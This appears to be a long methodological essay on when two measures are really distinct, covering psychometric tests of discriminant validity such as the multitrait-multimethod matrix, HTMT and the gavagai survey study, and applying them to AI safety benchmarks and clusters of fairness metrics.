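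But the percentage reduction is (x − y)/x, where x is the depth before surgery and y the depth after, so x is part of both quantities being compared. Depths before and after surgery had a correlation of 0.207. From this, Tu calculated that the expected correlation would be 0.63 if surgery worked equally well, in percentage terms, at every depth. The observed 0.354 is significantly lower (p = 0.014), so deeper pockets apparently improved by a smaller percentage, the opposite of the conclusion reached without this baseline.

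Stroke researchers have long disputed a similar problem. The "proportional recovery rule" holds that most patients regain a fixed share, roughly 70%, of the movement they could regain. Supporters often cited the strong correlation between patients' initial scores and their later change. Critics replied that if initial scores x and later scores y were unrelated and had equal variance, x would still have a correlation of −0.71 with the change, y − x, which is the part-whole result with a minus sign.

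Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, agree that zero is the wrong baseline. When x and y are uncorrelated, the correlation between x and y − x can't be positive. But they deny that coupling refutes the rule. If the patients who start worst really catch up, scores should be less spread out at follow-up than at the start, and coupling alone doesn't cause that. They found evidence of a real association in several datasets. A test with a maximum score can also reduce the spread, so a smaller spread doesn't prove the rule. A developer who reports that the least safe models improved most after safety training would need to rule out both coupling and the effect of a maximum score.

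### Simulating the baseline

Simulation gives a baseline even when the algebra is difficult. An auditor generates unrelated random inputs, puts them through both metrics' formulas, and records the correlation between the two scores. Repeating this thousands of times gives the range of correlations that the formulas produce by themselves, which the auditor can compare with the observed value.

*Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity Additive or Constrained?* applies the idea to studies that calculate the energy people use for activity by subtracting resting expenditure from total expenditure. In 100 simulated cases, basal and total expenditure had almost no correlation (0.02), but basal expenditure still correlated negatively with the calculated activity expenditure.

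Suppose safety indices 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.85 across 20 real models. The auditor simulates refusal, honesty and privacy scores as independent, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The simulated correlations center on about 0.5, and 95% fall between roughly 0.07 and 0.77. Since 0.85 is outside this range, the shared refusal score probably doesn't explain all of the correlation.

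Suppose the real refusal scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, while the honesty and privacy scores have 10. Simulations with these spreads produce correlations centered on 0.8 and mostly between 0.55 and 0.92, so 0.85 is unremarkable. If neither honesty nor privacy is related to refusal, an index correlation of 0.85 implies a correlation between honesty and privacy of 0.70 when all three spreads are equal, but only 0.25 with the wider refusal spread. The simulated inputs should therefore have the same spreads as the real scores. Shuffling each column of real scores among the models is an easy way to ensure this, and it also preserves any clustering near 100%.

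It is harder to decide whether the inputs should be independent. Tu criticizes an older method for assuming no correlation between measurements before and after treatment, since in practice they are usually correlated. Safety scores may likewise rise together as models become more capable. If every pair of components has a correlation of 0.3 and the spreads are equal, the baseline for the two indices is 0.73 instead of 0.5. Using the higher baseline changes the test to whether the indices agree more than loosely related tests would. If an auditor copies every correlation from the real data, the baseline will equal the observed 0.85 and the comparison will test nothing.

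When the component scores are public, the auditor can also correlate honesty with privacy directly. This is harder for metrics like precision and the true positive rate, because both ratios include the number of true positives.

### Overlap in wording

Two measures can also overlap in meaning without sharing any numbers. The psychologist Jan Smedslund has long argued that this undermines much of psychology. *What is psychologic?* (Smedslund, 1990) separates relationships that follow from the definitions of words from those that only observation can establish. Collecting data to study the first kind is "pseudo-empirical" research, such as a survey to find out whether people are surprised when something unexpected happens.

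Real questionnaires contain less obvious cases. *Is psychological science progressing?* (Smedslund, Arnulf and Smedslund, 2022) cites a marketing study that asked people how likely they were to "expect" to eat fish for dinner and how likely they were to "plan" to. Anyone who plans to eat fish presumably expects to, so we learn little about diets from a high correlation between the two answers. Smedslund's 1990 paper also discusses objections, including that word meanings depend on context and that basic concepts may not be universal. If so, researchers may need data to learn whether respondents use two words as the argument assumes.

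Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, tested how far the meaning of survey questions could account for the results. They used two algorithms that rate how similar two sentences are. One, latent semantic analysis, learns from the contexts in which words appear. It gives "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" a similarity of 0.80, although the sentences share no words. The researchers then used the similarity of each pair of survey questions to predict the correlation between people's answers. R² is the share of the variation in those correlations that the prediction accounts for.

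| Survey | Respondents | R² from question text | R² with scale membership added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, financial company | 1,649 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes, research agency | 255 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Leadership, job attitudes and work outcomes, armed forces | 981 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Personality, business students | 5,332 | 0.004 | not reported |

The respondents were in Norway and the leadership questionnaire was in Norwegian, but the algorithms processed English text, so shared vocabulary can't explain the match. The leadership results cast doubt on the idea that such surveys mainly reveal how leadership affects motivation and work. In *Measuring the menu, not the food*, Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024) conclude that much survey research measures how people talk about a subject rather than the subject itself. *Statistics is not measurement* (2025) similarly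 criticizes personality ratings, which ask about past behavior that researchers can no longer observe.

The 2014 predictions used more than the text. The algorithms rate "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, so their ratings don't show which correlations should be negative. For the leadership questionnaire, Arnulf and colleagues used leadership theory to assign minus signs to pairs involving two passive styles of leadership. They also fitted the regression weights to the survey results. The models in the right-hand column used information about which scale each question belongs to. Their average predicted correlations between scales matched the observed ones exactly, but a regression with a separate constant for each pair of scales would do so whatever the wording of the questions.

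Text similarity can reflect facts about the world as well as the meanings of words, so it doesn't prove that a relationship is purely semantic. In an example from Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, "The lawn is wet" has a similarity of 0.80 with "It is raining" and 0.44 with "The sun is shining". But rain wets lawns because of physics, not because of how "rain" is defined, and writers mention the two together partly because they have seen them together. Similarly, an algorithm trained on newspapers can predict a survey correlation because the writers knew something true about workplaces. High similarity is a good reason to suspect overlap, and researchers now use newer text-comparison tools to look for it, but someone still has to check whether one answer follows from the other.

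The personality test's R² of 0.004 is also ambiguous. Arnulf and colleagues expected this result because the test's designers chose more varied questions, but these fairly simple algorithms could have failed to detect overlap that a human reader would see.

### A questionnaire about a meaningless word

*A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) recounts how the psychologist Andrew Maul took an eight-question scale about whether people can change their intelligence, replaced "intelligence" with the made-up word "gavagai", and gave it to people to answer. One item became "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are".

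The 400 participants' answers passed the usual checks. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.91, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between the eight questions. Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations, found two factors that accounted for 99% of the shared variance. The scores also correlated at 0.41 with scores on the original intelligence scale. In two follow-ups, Maul used scrambled placeholder text and then items with no text except a number. Alpha was 0.96 both times.

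Maul concluded that researchers should expect good results on these checks from survey data by default, and should not treat them as evidence that a survey measures what it was meant to measure. Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, disagree that the checks failed. Respondents may have replaced "gavagai" with a trait of their own choosing and then answered eight nearly identical questions about it, which would make their answers consistent. The psychologist Raymond Cattell called such a scale a "bloated specific". A safety benchmark made of fifty rewordings of one harmful request would probably have a high alpha too, though it would cover only that request.

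Arias et al. tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with 610 people and asking them afterwards whether they had given the word a meaning. Of these, 81.3% said they had.

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | Share of participants | Alpha | Correlation with intelligence scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 12.6% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 17.9% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 50.8% | 0.94 | 0.43 |
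| None | 18.7% | 0.55 | 0.21 |

Most respondents were therefore answering a meaningful question, though not all the same one. The two-factor pattern came from the people who gave "gavagai" no meaning. One weakness is that participants saw the real intelligence questions before they explained the word, so some may have settled on "intelligence" only afterwards. But if meaning played no part, it would be odd for alpha to fall to 0.55 only in the group that reported no meaning.

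Torres Irribarra (2017), in *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined*, objects on other grounds. He argues that Maul focuses on whether psychological attributes exist and can be measured, and neglects a survey's purpose, which any validation has to consider.

Invented meanings can't easily explain the results for items without text, so Arias et al. ran a second study in which 548 people rated how well seven fake adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was 0.89, and a single-factor model fitted these answers better than it fitted answers about real adjectives for extraversion. But a model with three groups of respondents fitted even better. About 41% of people mostly chose "very inaccurate", 8% mostly chose the midpoint, and the rest spread their answers around. People who give the same answer to everything make the items correlate, whatever the items are about. Chatbots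 that refuse every prompt would likewise make the items in a refusal benchmark correlate.

The usual checks can still fail. In the same study, seven real questions chosen to be unrelated produced no factor at all.

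## How do psychologists test whether a new construct is really new?

A test whose questions correlate with each other may still measure something that an older test already covers. Psychologists therefore compare a new test with tests of other constructs, and a high correlation counts against the new test. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike checked the George Washington Social Intelligence Test this way. Its subtests on remembering faces, sense of humor and recognizing mental states correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated more strongly with a subtest of mental alertness in a similar format. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat this as the classic case of a test that failed because it correlated too highly with other tests.

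### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. The aim is to separate real agreement about a trait from method effects, such as those of a shared judge. In this invented example, a judge model and human experts each grade a panel of AI models for honesty and harmlessness.

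| | Honesty, judge | Harmlessness, judge | Honesty, experts | Harmlessness, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, judge | (0.90) | | | |
| Harmlessness, judge | 0.65 | (0.90) | | |
| Honesty, experts | 0.54 | 0.32 | (0.80) | |
| Harmlessness, experts | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with a repeat of itself, such as the same judge grading a second set of similar questions.

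Campbell and Fiske set four criteria. The first, which tests convergent validity, is that scores for the same trait from different methods should agree. Here the correlations are 0.54 for honesty and 0.58 for harmlessness, and both differ significantly from zero if the panel has at least 14 models. The other three criteria concern discriminant validity.

The two values should also be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.28 and 0.32. The example easily meets this requirement, but Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often did not.

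The third criterion is harder to meet. A measure should correlate more with another method's score for the same trait than with the same method's score for a different trait. The experts' scores pass, since their honesty and harmlessness grades correlate at only 0.40. The judge's two grades correlate at 0.65, so its scores fail, and its honesty score is easier to predict from its harmlessness score than from the experts' honesty score. Scores for different traits from different methods correlate at 0.28 and 0.32, and the gap between these figures and 0.65 is a rough sign of how much using the same judge adds to the correlation.

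Finally, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method is used. This criterion needs at least three traits, because two traits give only one correlation per method and so no pattern to compare. In Campbell and Fiske's made-up example, traits A and B correlate at 0.51 under one method and 0.68 under another. In both cases this is higher than either trait's correlation with C, so the example meets the criterion.

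Real data did much worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The correlation between the two ratings apparently came mostly from the raters.

The difference between two methods is a matter of degree. Using two judge models from the same developer is probably closer to repeating a measurement than to using independent methods. What counts as "method" also depends on the purpose of the test. A chatbot's tendency to refuse everything distorts a test of harmlessness, but it is the trait that a test of excessive refusal is meant to measure.

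Desai and colleagues have applied these ideas to 56 AI benchmarks, but psychologists rarely fill in the whole matrix. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) found 105 articles that assessed discriminant validity in three organizational research journals from 2013 to 2016, and only one used this approach. Most researchers have a single questionnaire that people answer once, so they need tests that work with one method.

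### Correcting for unreliability

Random error makes two measures look more different than they are. It adds to the variance of each score but not to their covariance, so it lowers the correlation. Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If two tests correlate at 0.72 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.72/0.8 = 0.90. An auditor who looked only at the 0.72 might mistake the tests for measures of related but clearly different things. Even two tests of exactly the same trait would correlate at only 0.80 with these reliabilities, so a rule that flags observed correlations above 0.85 would miss them.

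The correction needs a good estimate of reliability. Cronbach's alpha is too low when some questions measure the trait better than others, which makes the corrected correlation too high, sometimes above 1. The correction also removes only random error, not the inflation that comes from using the same judge for both scores. In the matrix above, the shared judge had already inflated the correlation between its two scores, and the correction raises it further, from 0.65 to 0.72.

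Rönkkö and Cho prefer confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates the corrected correlation as part of a statistical model. The researcher specifies which items measure which construct, and the model represents each construct as a factor. It estimates how strongly each item depends on its factor (the item's "loading") and how strongly the factors correlate. Unlike Spearman's formula, this method lets the researcher see when the specified structure fits the data badly and revise it. Marsh and colleagues have extended Campbell and Fiske's framework to correlations between such factors.

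### The Fornell-Larcker criterion

Researchers still have to decide how high a correlation is too high. The Fornell-Larcker criterion, from 1981, uses the "average variance extracted" (AVE). For items with a variance of 1, this is the average squared loading:

AVE = (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)/k

Under one criterion, two constructs are distinct if the average variance extracted (AVE) of each is larger than the squared correlation between their factors. *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales* (Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters, 2025) reviewed 79 articles that developed scales for marketing research, and 43 of them used this criterion.

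Comparing the AVE with the squared correlation can give badly wrong results because the AVE describes a single average item, while researchers use the whole scale. Rönkkö and Cho give two examples. In the first, all loadings are 0.72 and the factors correlate at 0.75. The AVE is 0.52 and the squared correlation is 0.56, so the constructs fail the test. In the second, all loadings are 0.92 and the factors correlate at 0.91. The AVE is 0.85 and the squared correlation is 0.83, so the constructs pass, even though they are much more alike than the first pair.

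Rönkkö and Cho simulated scales whose items had loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With 1,000 respondents and a true correlation of 0.7, the criterion gave a false alarm in 98.8% of cases.

Yet Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015) had complained in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling* that the test misses real problems. Both complaints can be right, because Henseler and colleagues studied a different family of statistical models. A common technique in that family, partial least squares, overestimates how reliable the items are. Many users also compare the AVE with the square of the uncorrected correlation, which makes the test easier to pass.

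### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Henseler and colleagues proposed the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) as a replacement. It requires only the correlations between items:

HTMT = average correlation between the two scales' items / √(average correlation within scale 1 × average correlation within scale 2)

*HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) gives an example in which items from different scales correlate at 0.5 on average, and items within the two scales at 0.7 and 0.4. The ratio is 0.5/√(0.7 × 0.4) = 0.945. This exceeds both of the usual cut-offs, a strict 0.85 and a more lenient 0.90, so the scales fail the test for distinctness.

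Despite its name, the ratio doesn't require more than one method. Rönkkö and Cho proved that it is algebraically the same as Spearman's correction with a version of Cronbach's alpha as the reliability, so it has the same weakness when items differ in quality. For example, if both scales have items with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the true correlation is 0.80, the average correlation is 0.33 within each scale and 0.288 between them. The ratio is then 0.87, and the scales wrongly fail the 0.85 cut-off.

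Roemer and colleagues fix this by replacing the ordinary averages with geometric means, which give exactly 0.80 in this case. The new version works only if all the item correlations are positive. Like the old one, it can't show whether a shared judge or similar wording has inflated the correlations.

### Rönkkö and Cho's graded cut-offs

Rönkkö and Cho say that two measures of supposedly distinct constructs have discriminant validity if the corrected correlation between them is low enough that researchers can reasonably treat them as measures of different things. They deliberately leave a cut-off out of the definition, but for practical use they suggest grading the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the factor correlation.

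| Upper end of the interval | Grade |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | No problem |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | Marginal problem |
| 0.9 to just under 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or more | Severe problem |

If the correlation is negative, the same grades apply to the lower end of the interval with its minus sign removed.

The grade depends on the amount of data because it is based on the upper end of the interval. Even an ordinary correlation of 0.75 has an interval from about 0.46 to 0.90 if it comes from only 20 AI models. An evaluation suite tested on a small number of models will therefore rarely be graded "no problem", which seems right, because a high correlation can't be ruled out with so few models.

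The cut-offs come from what researchers have accepted in the past. In published studies, researchers almost always treated corrected correlations above 0.9 as a problem and those below 0.8 as acceptable, but they disagreed about the range between. Rönkkö and Cho argue that simulations can't determine the right cut-off, because whoever designs a simulation has to decide in advance which correlations count as too high.

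They also give examples in which any cut-off would mislead. Biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population, but they are different things with different causes. In another example, one thermometer works only above freezing and another only below it, and each shows zero when the temperature is out of range. Their readings correlate at only about 0.45, although both measure temperature. A very easy and a very hard jailbreak test could have a similarly low correlation if most models get full marks on the first or zero on the second.

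### A cut-off based on reliability

Pieters and colleagues object that fixed cut-offs such as 0.85 are arbitrary. They propose a standard that researchers can calculate from the data, based on the idea that a construct should be more closely related to its own scale than to another construct. They first check that the factor correlation is below 1. Then they check that it is below the square root of each scale's "congeneric reliability" (CR), which for items with a variance of 1 is

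CR = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)]

The square root of composite reliability (CR) is the correlation between a construct and the total score on its scale. In one example, two scales have reliabilities of 0.804 and 0.742, with square roots of 0.90 and 0.86. The correlation between the two factors is 0.80, which is below both square roots. With 100 respondents, the difference is too uncertain for the constructs to pass the test, but with 1,000, both clearly pass.

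Pieters and colleagues reanalysed 13 pairs of constructs from seven articles that had reported problems, mostly under the Fornell-Larcker criterion. Six pairs fully met the new standard, and one met it for only one of its two scales. Four pairs had correlations that could be distinguished from a perfect correlation but failed the reliability check. The other two had correlations that could not be distinguished from a perfect one.

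The new standard avoids the mistake of judging a scale by its average item, but it is easier to pass with longer scales. The limit is 0.86 for three items that each have a loading of 0.7, and 0.96 for twelve such items. A factor correlation of 0.90 would therefore fail with the short scales and could pass with the long ones, even though the constructs are equally similar. In the reanalysis, two constructs with a correlation of 0.862 failed the reliability check on two-item scales, while two with a correlation of 0.890 passed on scales of six and twenty items.

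Pieters and colleagues warn against padding scales with synonyms to raise their reliability. The risk is at least as great for AI benchmarks, because developers can easily generate thousands of rewordings of one prompt. Auditors would do well to report the factor correlation along with the result of this test.

### Incremental validity

A new measure may be worth having even if it overlaps heavily with an old one, provided that it improves predictions. Incremental validity is the extra share of variance in some outcome, such as school grades, that the new measure accounts for once the old one is in the model. With one old and one new measure, it is

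ΔR² = (r_new − r_old × r_between)² / (1 − r_between²)

where r_new and r_old are the measures' correlations with the outcome and r_between is their correlation with each other. If both measures correlate at 0.20 with grades and at 0.66 with each other, the old one alone accounts for 4% of the variance in grades, and the new one adds 0.8 percentage points.

A small gain like this doesn't prove that the new measure captures a new trait. Two tests of exactly the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.8, would correlate at 0.80. If each correlates at 0.40 with the outcome, the first test accounts for 16% of the variance and the second adds 1.8 percentage points, more than in the previous example. The second test helps only because two noisy measurements capture the trait more accurately than one. To show that a construct is new, researchers therefore have to allow for measurement error here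 too.

### Grit and conscientiousness

Grit combines perseverance with lasting interest in long-term goals. The psychologist Angela Duckworth made it famous as a predictor of success. Education Next's *Much Ado About Grit?* describes widespread interest among US states in using "non-academic" factors like grit to judge schools. Critics suspected that grit was mostly conscientiousness, a much older personality trait, under a new name.

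*Much ado about grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) combined 584 results from 88 samples totalling 66,807 people. Grit and conscientiousness had an observed correlation of 0.66, which rose to 0.84 after correction for unreliability. These figures suggest that the two share 44% and 71% of their variance, respectively. On Rönkkö and Cho's scale, 0.84 would be a marginal problem if its confidence interval stays below 0.9. Overlap this large is serious for a construct whose appeal depended on being new, but it doesn't show that the two are identical. Rönkkö and Cho point out that other researchers had accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct despite a corrected correlation of 0.83.

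The evidence that grit predicts performance was also weaker than its popularity suggested. According to Nautilus' *The Weak Case for Grit*, many of the studies that Duckworth cited for grit's usefulness never compared it with conscientiousness, or found that it did no better than traditional measures. Credé and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between grit and performance, and they could not confirm that grit's components form a single higher-order trait.

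Duckworth replied that grit belongs to the conscientiousness family but has some predictive power of its own. The meta-analysis partly supports this. The perseverance component predicted academic performance even after Credé and colleagues controlled for conscientiousness, and Iowa State University (2016) reported that it predicted high school grades better than the overall grit score did. So the best argument for keeping any part of the grit scale supports keeping only perseverance. Combining it with a weaker predictor seems to have made the measure worse.

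### Finding duplicates from their wording

Studies like this take years, and psychology has tens of thousands of constructs. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, tested a much faster way to find candidates. They used a language model to turn the text of 4,452 personality items into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then averaged the item embeddings within each of 459 scales to get one embedding per scale, and made separate embeddings of the scales' names.

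Two scales with similar items but dissimilar names are a possible jangle fallacy, and two with similar names but dissimilar items are a possible jingle fallacy. Wulff and Mata checked whether the embeddings reflect how people answer by using them to predict results from real surveys. The table gives the correlation between predicted and observed values for items in the model's training data and for items outside it.

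| Predicted quantity | Items seen in training | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between items | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Correlations between scales | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Internal consistency of a scale (alpha) | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The right-hand column matters more for a new scale. A correlation of 0.64 means that the text accounts for about 41% of the variation in item correlations. The simpler algorithms that Arnulf and colleagues used in 2014 accounted for only 0.4% on a different personality questionnaire, probably at least partly because the algorithms were weak. The comparison is rough, though, because Wulff and Mata trained their model on 200,000 pairs of personality items and predicted the size of each correlation but not its sign.

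The figures also don't show what share of the flagged duplicates are real. That depends on how similar two scales must be to count as the same, and Wulff and Mata call their cut-off "arbitrary but principled". They assumed that personality has at least five distinct constructs. If the scales were spread evenly over five, about 80% of all pairs would belong to different constructs, so they treated the least similar 80% as distinct. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, calls the cut-off largely arbitrary and adds that embeddings from modern language models mix meaning with surface features such as punctuation and word frequency.

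Similar wording can also hide a real difference. Wulff and Mata give the example of how stressed people feel and their level of the stress hormone cortisol, which are related in meaning but may be distinct in theory. Researchers can therefore use embeddings to choose which pairs to test, but they still need data on how people respond. For AI benchmarks, embeddings would also miss duplication caused by a shared judge, because the judge is not part of the items' text.

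### What these tests cannot settle

All of these methods except embeddings and incremental validity need several measurements of each construct. A factor model with three items can estimate its three loadings from the three correlations between the items. With two items, the model has only one correlation for two loadings, so infinitely many pairs of loadings fit equally well. Many AI benchmarks report a single overall score, which provides even less information. A developer can split a benchmark into subsets and treat them as items, but scores on subsets that share a judge or a prompt template will correlate partly for that reason.

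*What are we really measuring?* raises a related problem with factor analysis. Items may form separate factors because they use different vocabulary, not because they reflect different psychological processes. Researchers can then count one construct as two even though the model fits well.

The choice of people or models also affects how strongly two measures correlate. Rönkkö and Cho imagine a study of hair color and gender that includes only blonde men and dark-haired women. The two variables would be perfectly correlated in that sample, although they are almost unrelated in the population. A panel of AI models could have the same problem if every developer trains for honesty and harmlessness together.

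A corrected correlation close to 1 can therefore have very different explanations. One metric may follow from the other by definition, as attack success rate follows from robustness when the judge has only two verdicts, or the metrics may measure different properties that happen to go together in every system tested so far. Rönkkö and Cho advise researchers to look for overlap between the concepts first, then check the statistical model for mistakes, and then collect different data. For AI metrics, the first step includes the algebra and the search for counterexamples described earlier. No model can break a correlation that follows from the definitions, but a model trained for just one of the properties could break a correlation that exists only because developers train for both together.

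## How many different things do fairness metrics measure?

Algebra limits how many independent fairness metrics one test set can support, but metrics with quite different formulas may still rank real models alike. Majumder and colleagues tried to count the groups of similar metrics from data. They took 30 metrics from AIF360, 26 that evaluate a model's predictions and four that describe a dataset before training. They computed these metrics on seven datasets with three training methods, including plain logistic regression, and repeated each experiment 25 times. The 26 classification metrics fell into seven clusters, and the four dataset metrics fell into three.

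Majumder and colleagues therefore recommend that testers decide which type of fairness matters, look up the clusters for that type, and test one metric from each. Whether this shortcut is safe depends on how similar the metrics in a cluster are.

### What the cut at 0.57 assumes

Majumder and colleagues turned each Spearman correlation ρ into a distance:

d = 1 − |ρ|

The formula ignores the sign of the correlation, so the gaps in true positive and false negative rates, which always have a correlation of −1, are at distance 0. The clustering starts with each metric in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the average distance between a member of one and a member of the other. A tree diagram, or dendrogram, records the distance of each merge. Cutting the tree at 0.57 undoes every merge above that distance and leaves the seven clusters.

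A distance of 0.57 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.43. Two metrics with that correlation share about 18% of the variance in their rankings. Rönkkö and Cho see no problem in treating two psychological constructs as distinct when their correlation is below 0.8. The clusters are therefore better described as families of related metrics than as sets of duplicates.

Averaging correlations can also put weakly related metrics in the same cluster. Suppose metrics A and B correlate at 0.7, A and C at 0.6, and B and C at 0.3. A and B merge first. C's average correlation with them is 0.45, so it joins their cluster. A tester who measures only one metric per cluster might then choose B and assume that it covers C.

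Majumder and colleagues found the same clusters for any cut between 0.49 and 0.64, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.57. But even the strictest of these cuts, 0.49, requires an average correlation of only 0.51. A cut at 0.2 would require an average correlation of 0.8. It could not give fewer clusters and would probably give more.

Counting clusters of correlated metrics can overstate the number of independent quantities. On a fixed test set, two groups' confusion tables have at most four free numbers between them, yet metrics computed from those tables can form more than four clusters, because correlation misses some exact relationships. For example, if four models have gaps of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the signed gap determines the absolute gap, but the correlation between them is 0.

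### Disagreement that comes from cutoffs

Metrics in the same cluster can still lead to opposite conclusions about fairness. The generalized entropy index and the coefficient of variation did so on five of the seven datasets because Majumder and colleagues applied the same limit of 0.1 to both.

With AIF360's old formula, 2 × √index, the coefficient was below 0.1 only if the index was below 0.0025. Any model with an index between 0.0025 and 0.1 therefore passes on the index and fails on the coefficient. When false positives and false negatives are equally common, the index is half the error rate, so these limits correspond to error rates of 0.5% and 20%. Most classifiers that anyone would want to use fall between them. With the corrected formula, the range is still 1% to 20%. When the two metrics disagree in this way, we therefore learn almost nothing about the model except that its error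 rate is neither very low nor very high.

Errors in the tables add to the apparent disagreement. The two verdicts on the German credit data described earlier contradict each other, and if the medians are right, the "unfair" verdict for the false negative gap is the wrong one. Three other verdicts for the same dataset also contradict their medians.

Researchers also draw the line in different places. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) trained a logistic regression on the German credit data and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women.

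| Rate | Men | Women | Verdict on the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.81 | 0.75 | Violated |
| True positive rate | 0.86 | 0.86 | Satisfied |
| False positive rate | 0.70 | 0.55 | Violated |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.74 | Satisfied |

Verma and Rubin judged the gaps without a fixed cutoff. They called the selection-rate gap of 0.06 a violation but accepted a gap of 0.03 in selection rates after controlling for factors such as credit history. Both gaps would pass under Majumder and colleagues' cutoff of 0.1. The cutoff also affects how redundant the metrics look. If it is very loose, every model passes on every metric, so even unrelated metrics agree. Correlations between the scores avoid this problem because they don't need a cutoff.

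### Can data overrule a formula?

Majumder and colleagues argue that researchers should trust measurements over formulas when deciding whether two metrics are the same. They cite Verma and Rubin's results as a case where the data differ from the mathematical prediction. Verma and Rubin note that a classifier with equal precision for two groups must also have equal "false discovery rates", the share of approved applicants who turn out to be bad risks. They report precision of 0.73 and 0.74 for the two groups, and false discovery rates of 0.27 and 0.26.

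Within each sex, precision and the false discovery rate add up to 1, as the mathematics requires. Precision differs by 0.01 between men and women, so the false discovery rate does too. The classifier narrowly misses exact equality on both metrics, but Verma and Rubin consider the difference too small to matter.

The rest of their results also fit the formulas, and the published precision figures can be calculated from each group's selection rate, TPR and FPR. The selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the share of the group with good credit. Solving for p gives about 0.69 for men and 0.65 for women. Precision is p × TPR divided by the selection rate, which gives 0.73 for men and 0.74 for women.

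The other example in Majumder and colleagues' argument depends on the mistake described earlier about the complement of the true positive rate. If a table of results seems to violate an exact identity, either someone has misstated the identity, as here, or the table contains an error.

People make mistakes when they analyze formulas. For example, Verma and Rubin incorrectly write that when good credit is equally common among men and women, equal true positive rates are equivalent to equal selection rates. If half of each group has good credit and both true positive rates are 0.8, false positive rates of 0.2 for one group and 0.4 for the other give selection rates of 0.5 and 0.6. It is good to check algebra against data, since trying a few numbers would have exposed this mistake.

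A weaker version of Majumder and colleagues' argument also holds. Researchers can use formulas to show that two metrics must agree or that they can differ, but they need data to learn how often the metrics differ among models trained in practice. Their findings then apply only to models and datasets like the ones they tested.

### Sampling thousands of models

Anahideh and colleagues generated their own models to make up for the shortage. They divided the training records into four cells, by group and by outcome, and drew samples from the cells in random proportions. They trained a classifier on each sample and calculated 16 metrics for it. They trained 1,000 classifiers this way, discarded any with accuracy below 50%, computed Pearson correlations between the metrics, and averaged the results over 30 rounds.

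The method gives precise estimates of correlations, but in an artificial population. A sample with many repayers from group 1 and many defaulters from group 2 tends to produce a classifier that approves too many people in group 1 and too few in group 2. This widens the gaps in selection, true positive and false positive rates together. The sampling itself therefore creates some of the correlation between these gaps, and more rounds of sampling can't remove it.

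Anahideh and colleagues choose representative metrics by picking one at random and grouping it with every metric whose correlation with it is at least τ. They repeat this with the remaining metrics until none are left, run the procedure several times, and keep the smallest set of representatives. They tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.9 and used 0.5 for their diagrams of the groups. At 0.5, a representative may share only 25% of its variance with a metric it represents.

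In the experiments, the number of representative metrics rose with τ, varied between datasets, and was generally higher for neural networks than for linear models. Correlations between the metrics were also weaker for neural networks, perhaps because more flexible models can be unfair in more ways. These results are evidence against using one fixed list of clusters for every model, which the shortcut requires.

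Unlike Majumder and colleagues, Anahideh and colleagues keep the sign of the correlation. Equal opportunity and the false negative rate difference therefore have a strong negative correlation and fall into different groups. The two are the same gap with opposite signs, so if a developer shrinks a true positive rate gap from −0.20 to −0.10, the false negative rate gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10. Anahideh and colleagues conclude instead that reducing unfairness on one will worsen it on the other.

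Ignoring the sign of the correlation fixes this case but can hide a real trade-off. If two gaps are both measured as distances from zero and still correlate negatively, one tends to grow as the other shrinks, so a single metric shouldn't represent both. A better procedure would first convert every metric to its distance from the fair value, then keep the sign of each correlation.

Anahideh and colleagues also offer a lemma that is meant to guarantee that the representatives work. It says that if unfairness on a representative falls by ε, unfairness on every metric in its group falls by at least τε. The proof assumes that the change in the other metric is the correlation r times the change in the representative. But the slope of a regression line is

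r × (standard deviation of the other metric) / (standard deviation of the representative)

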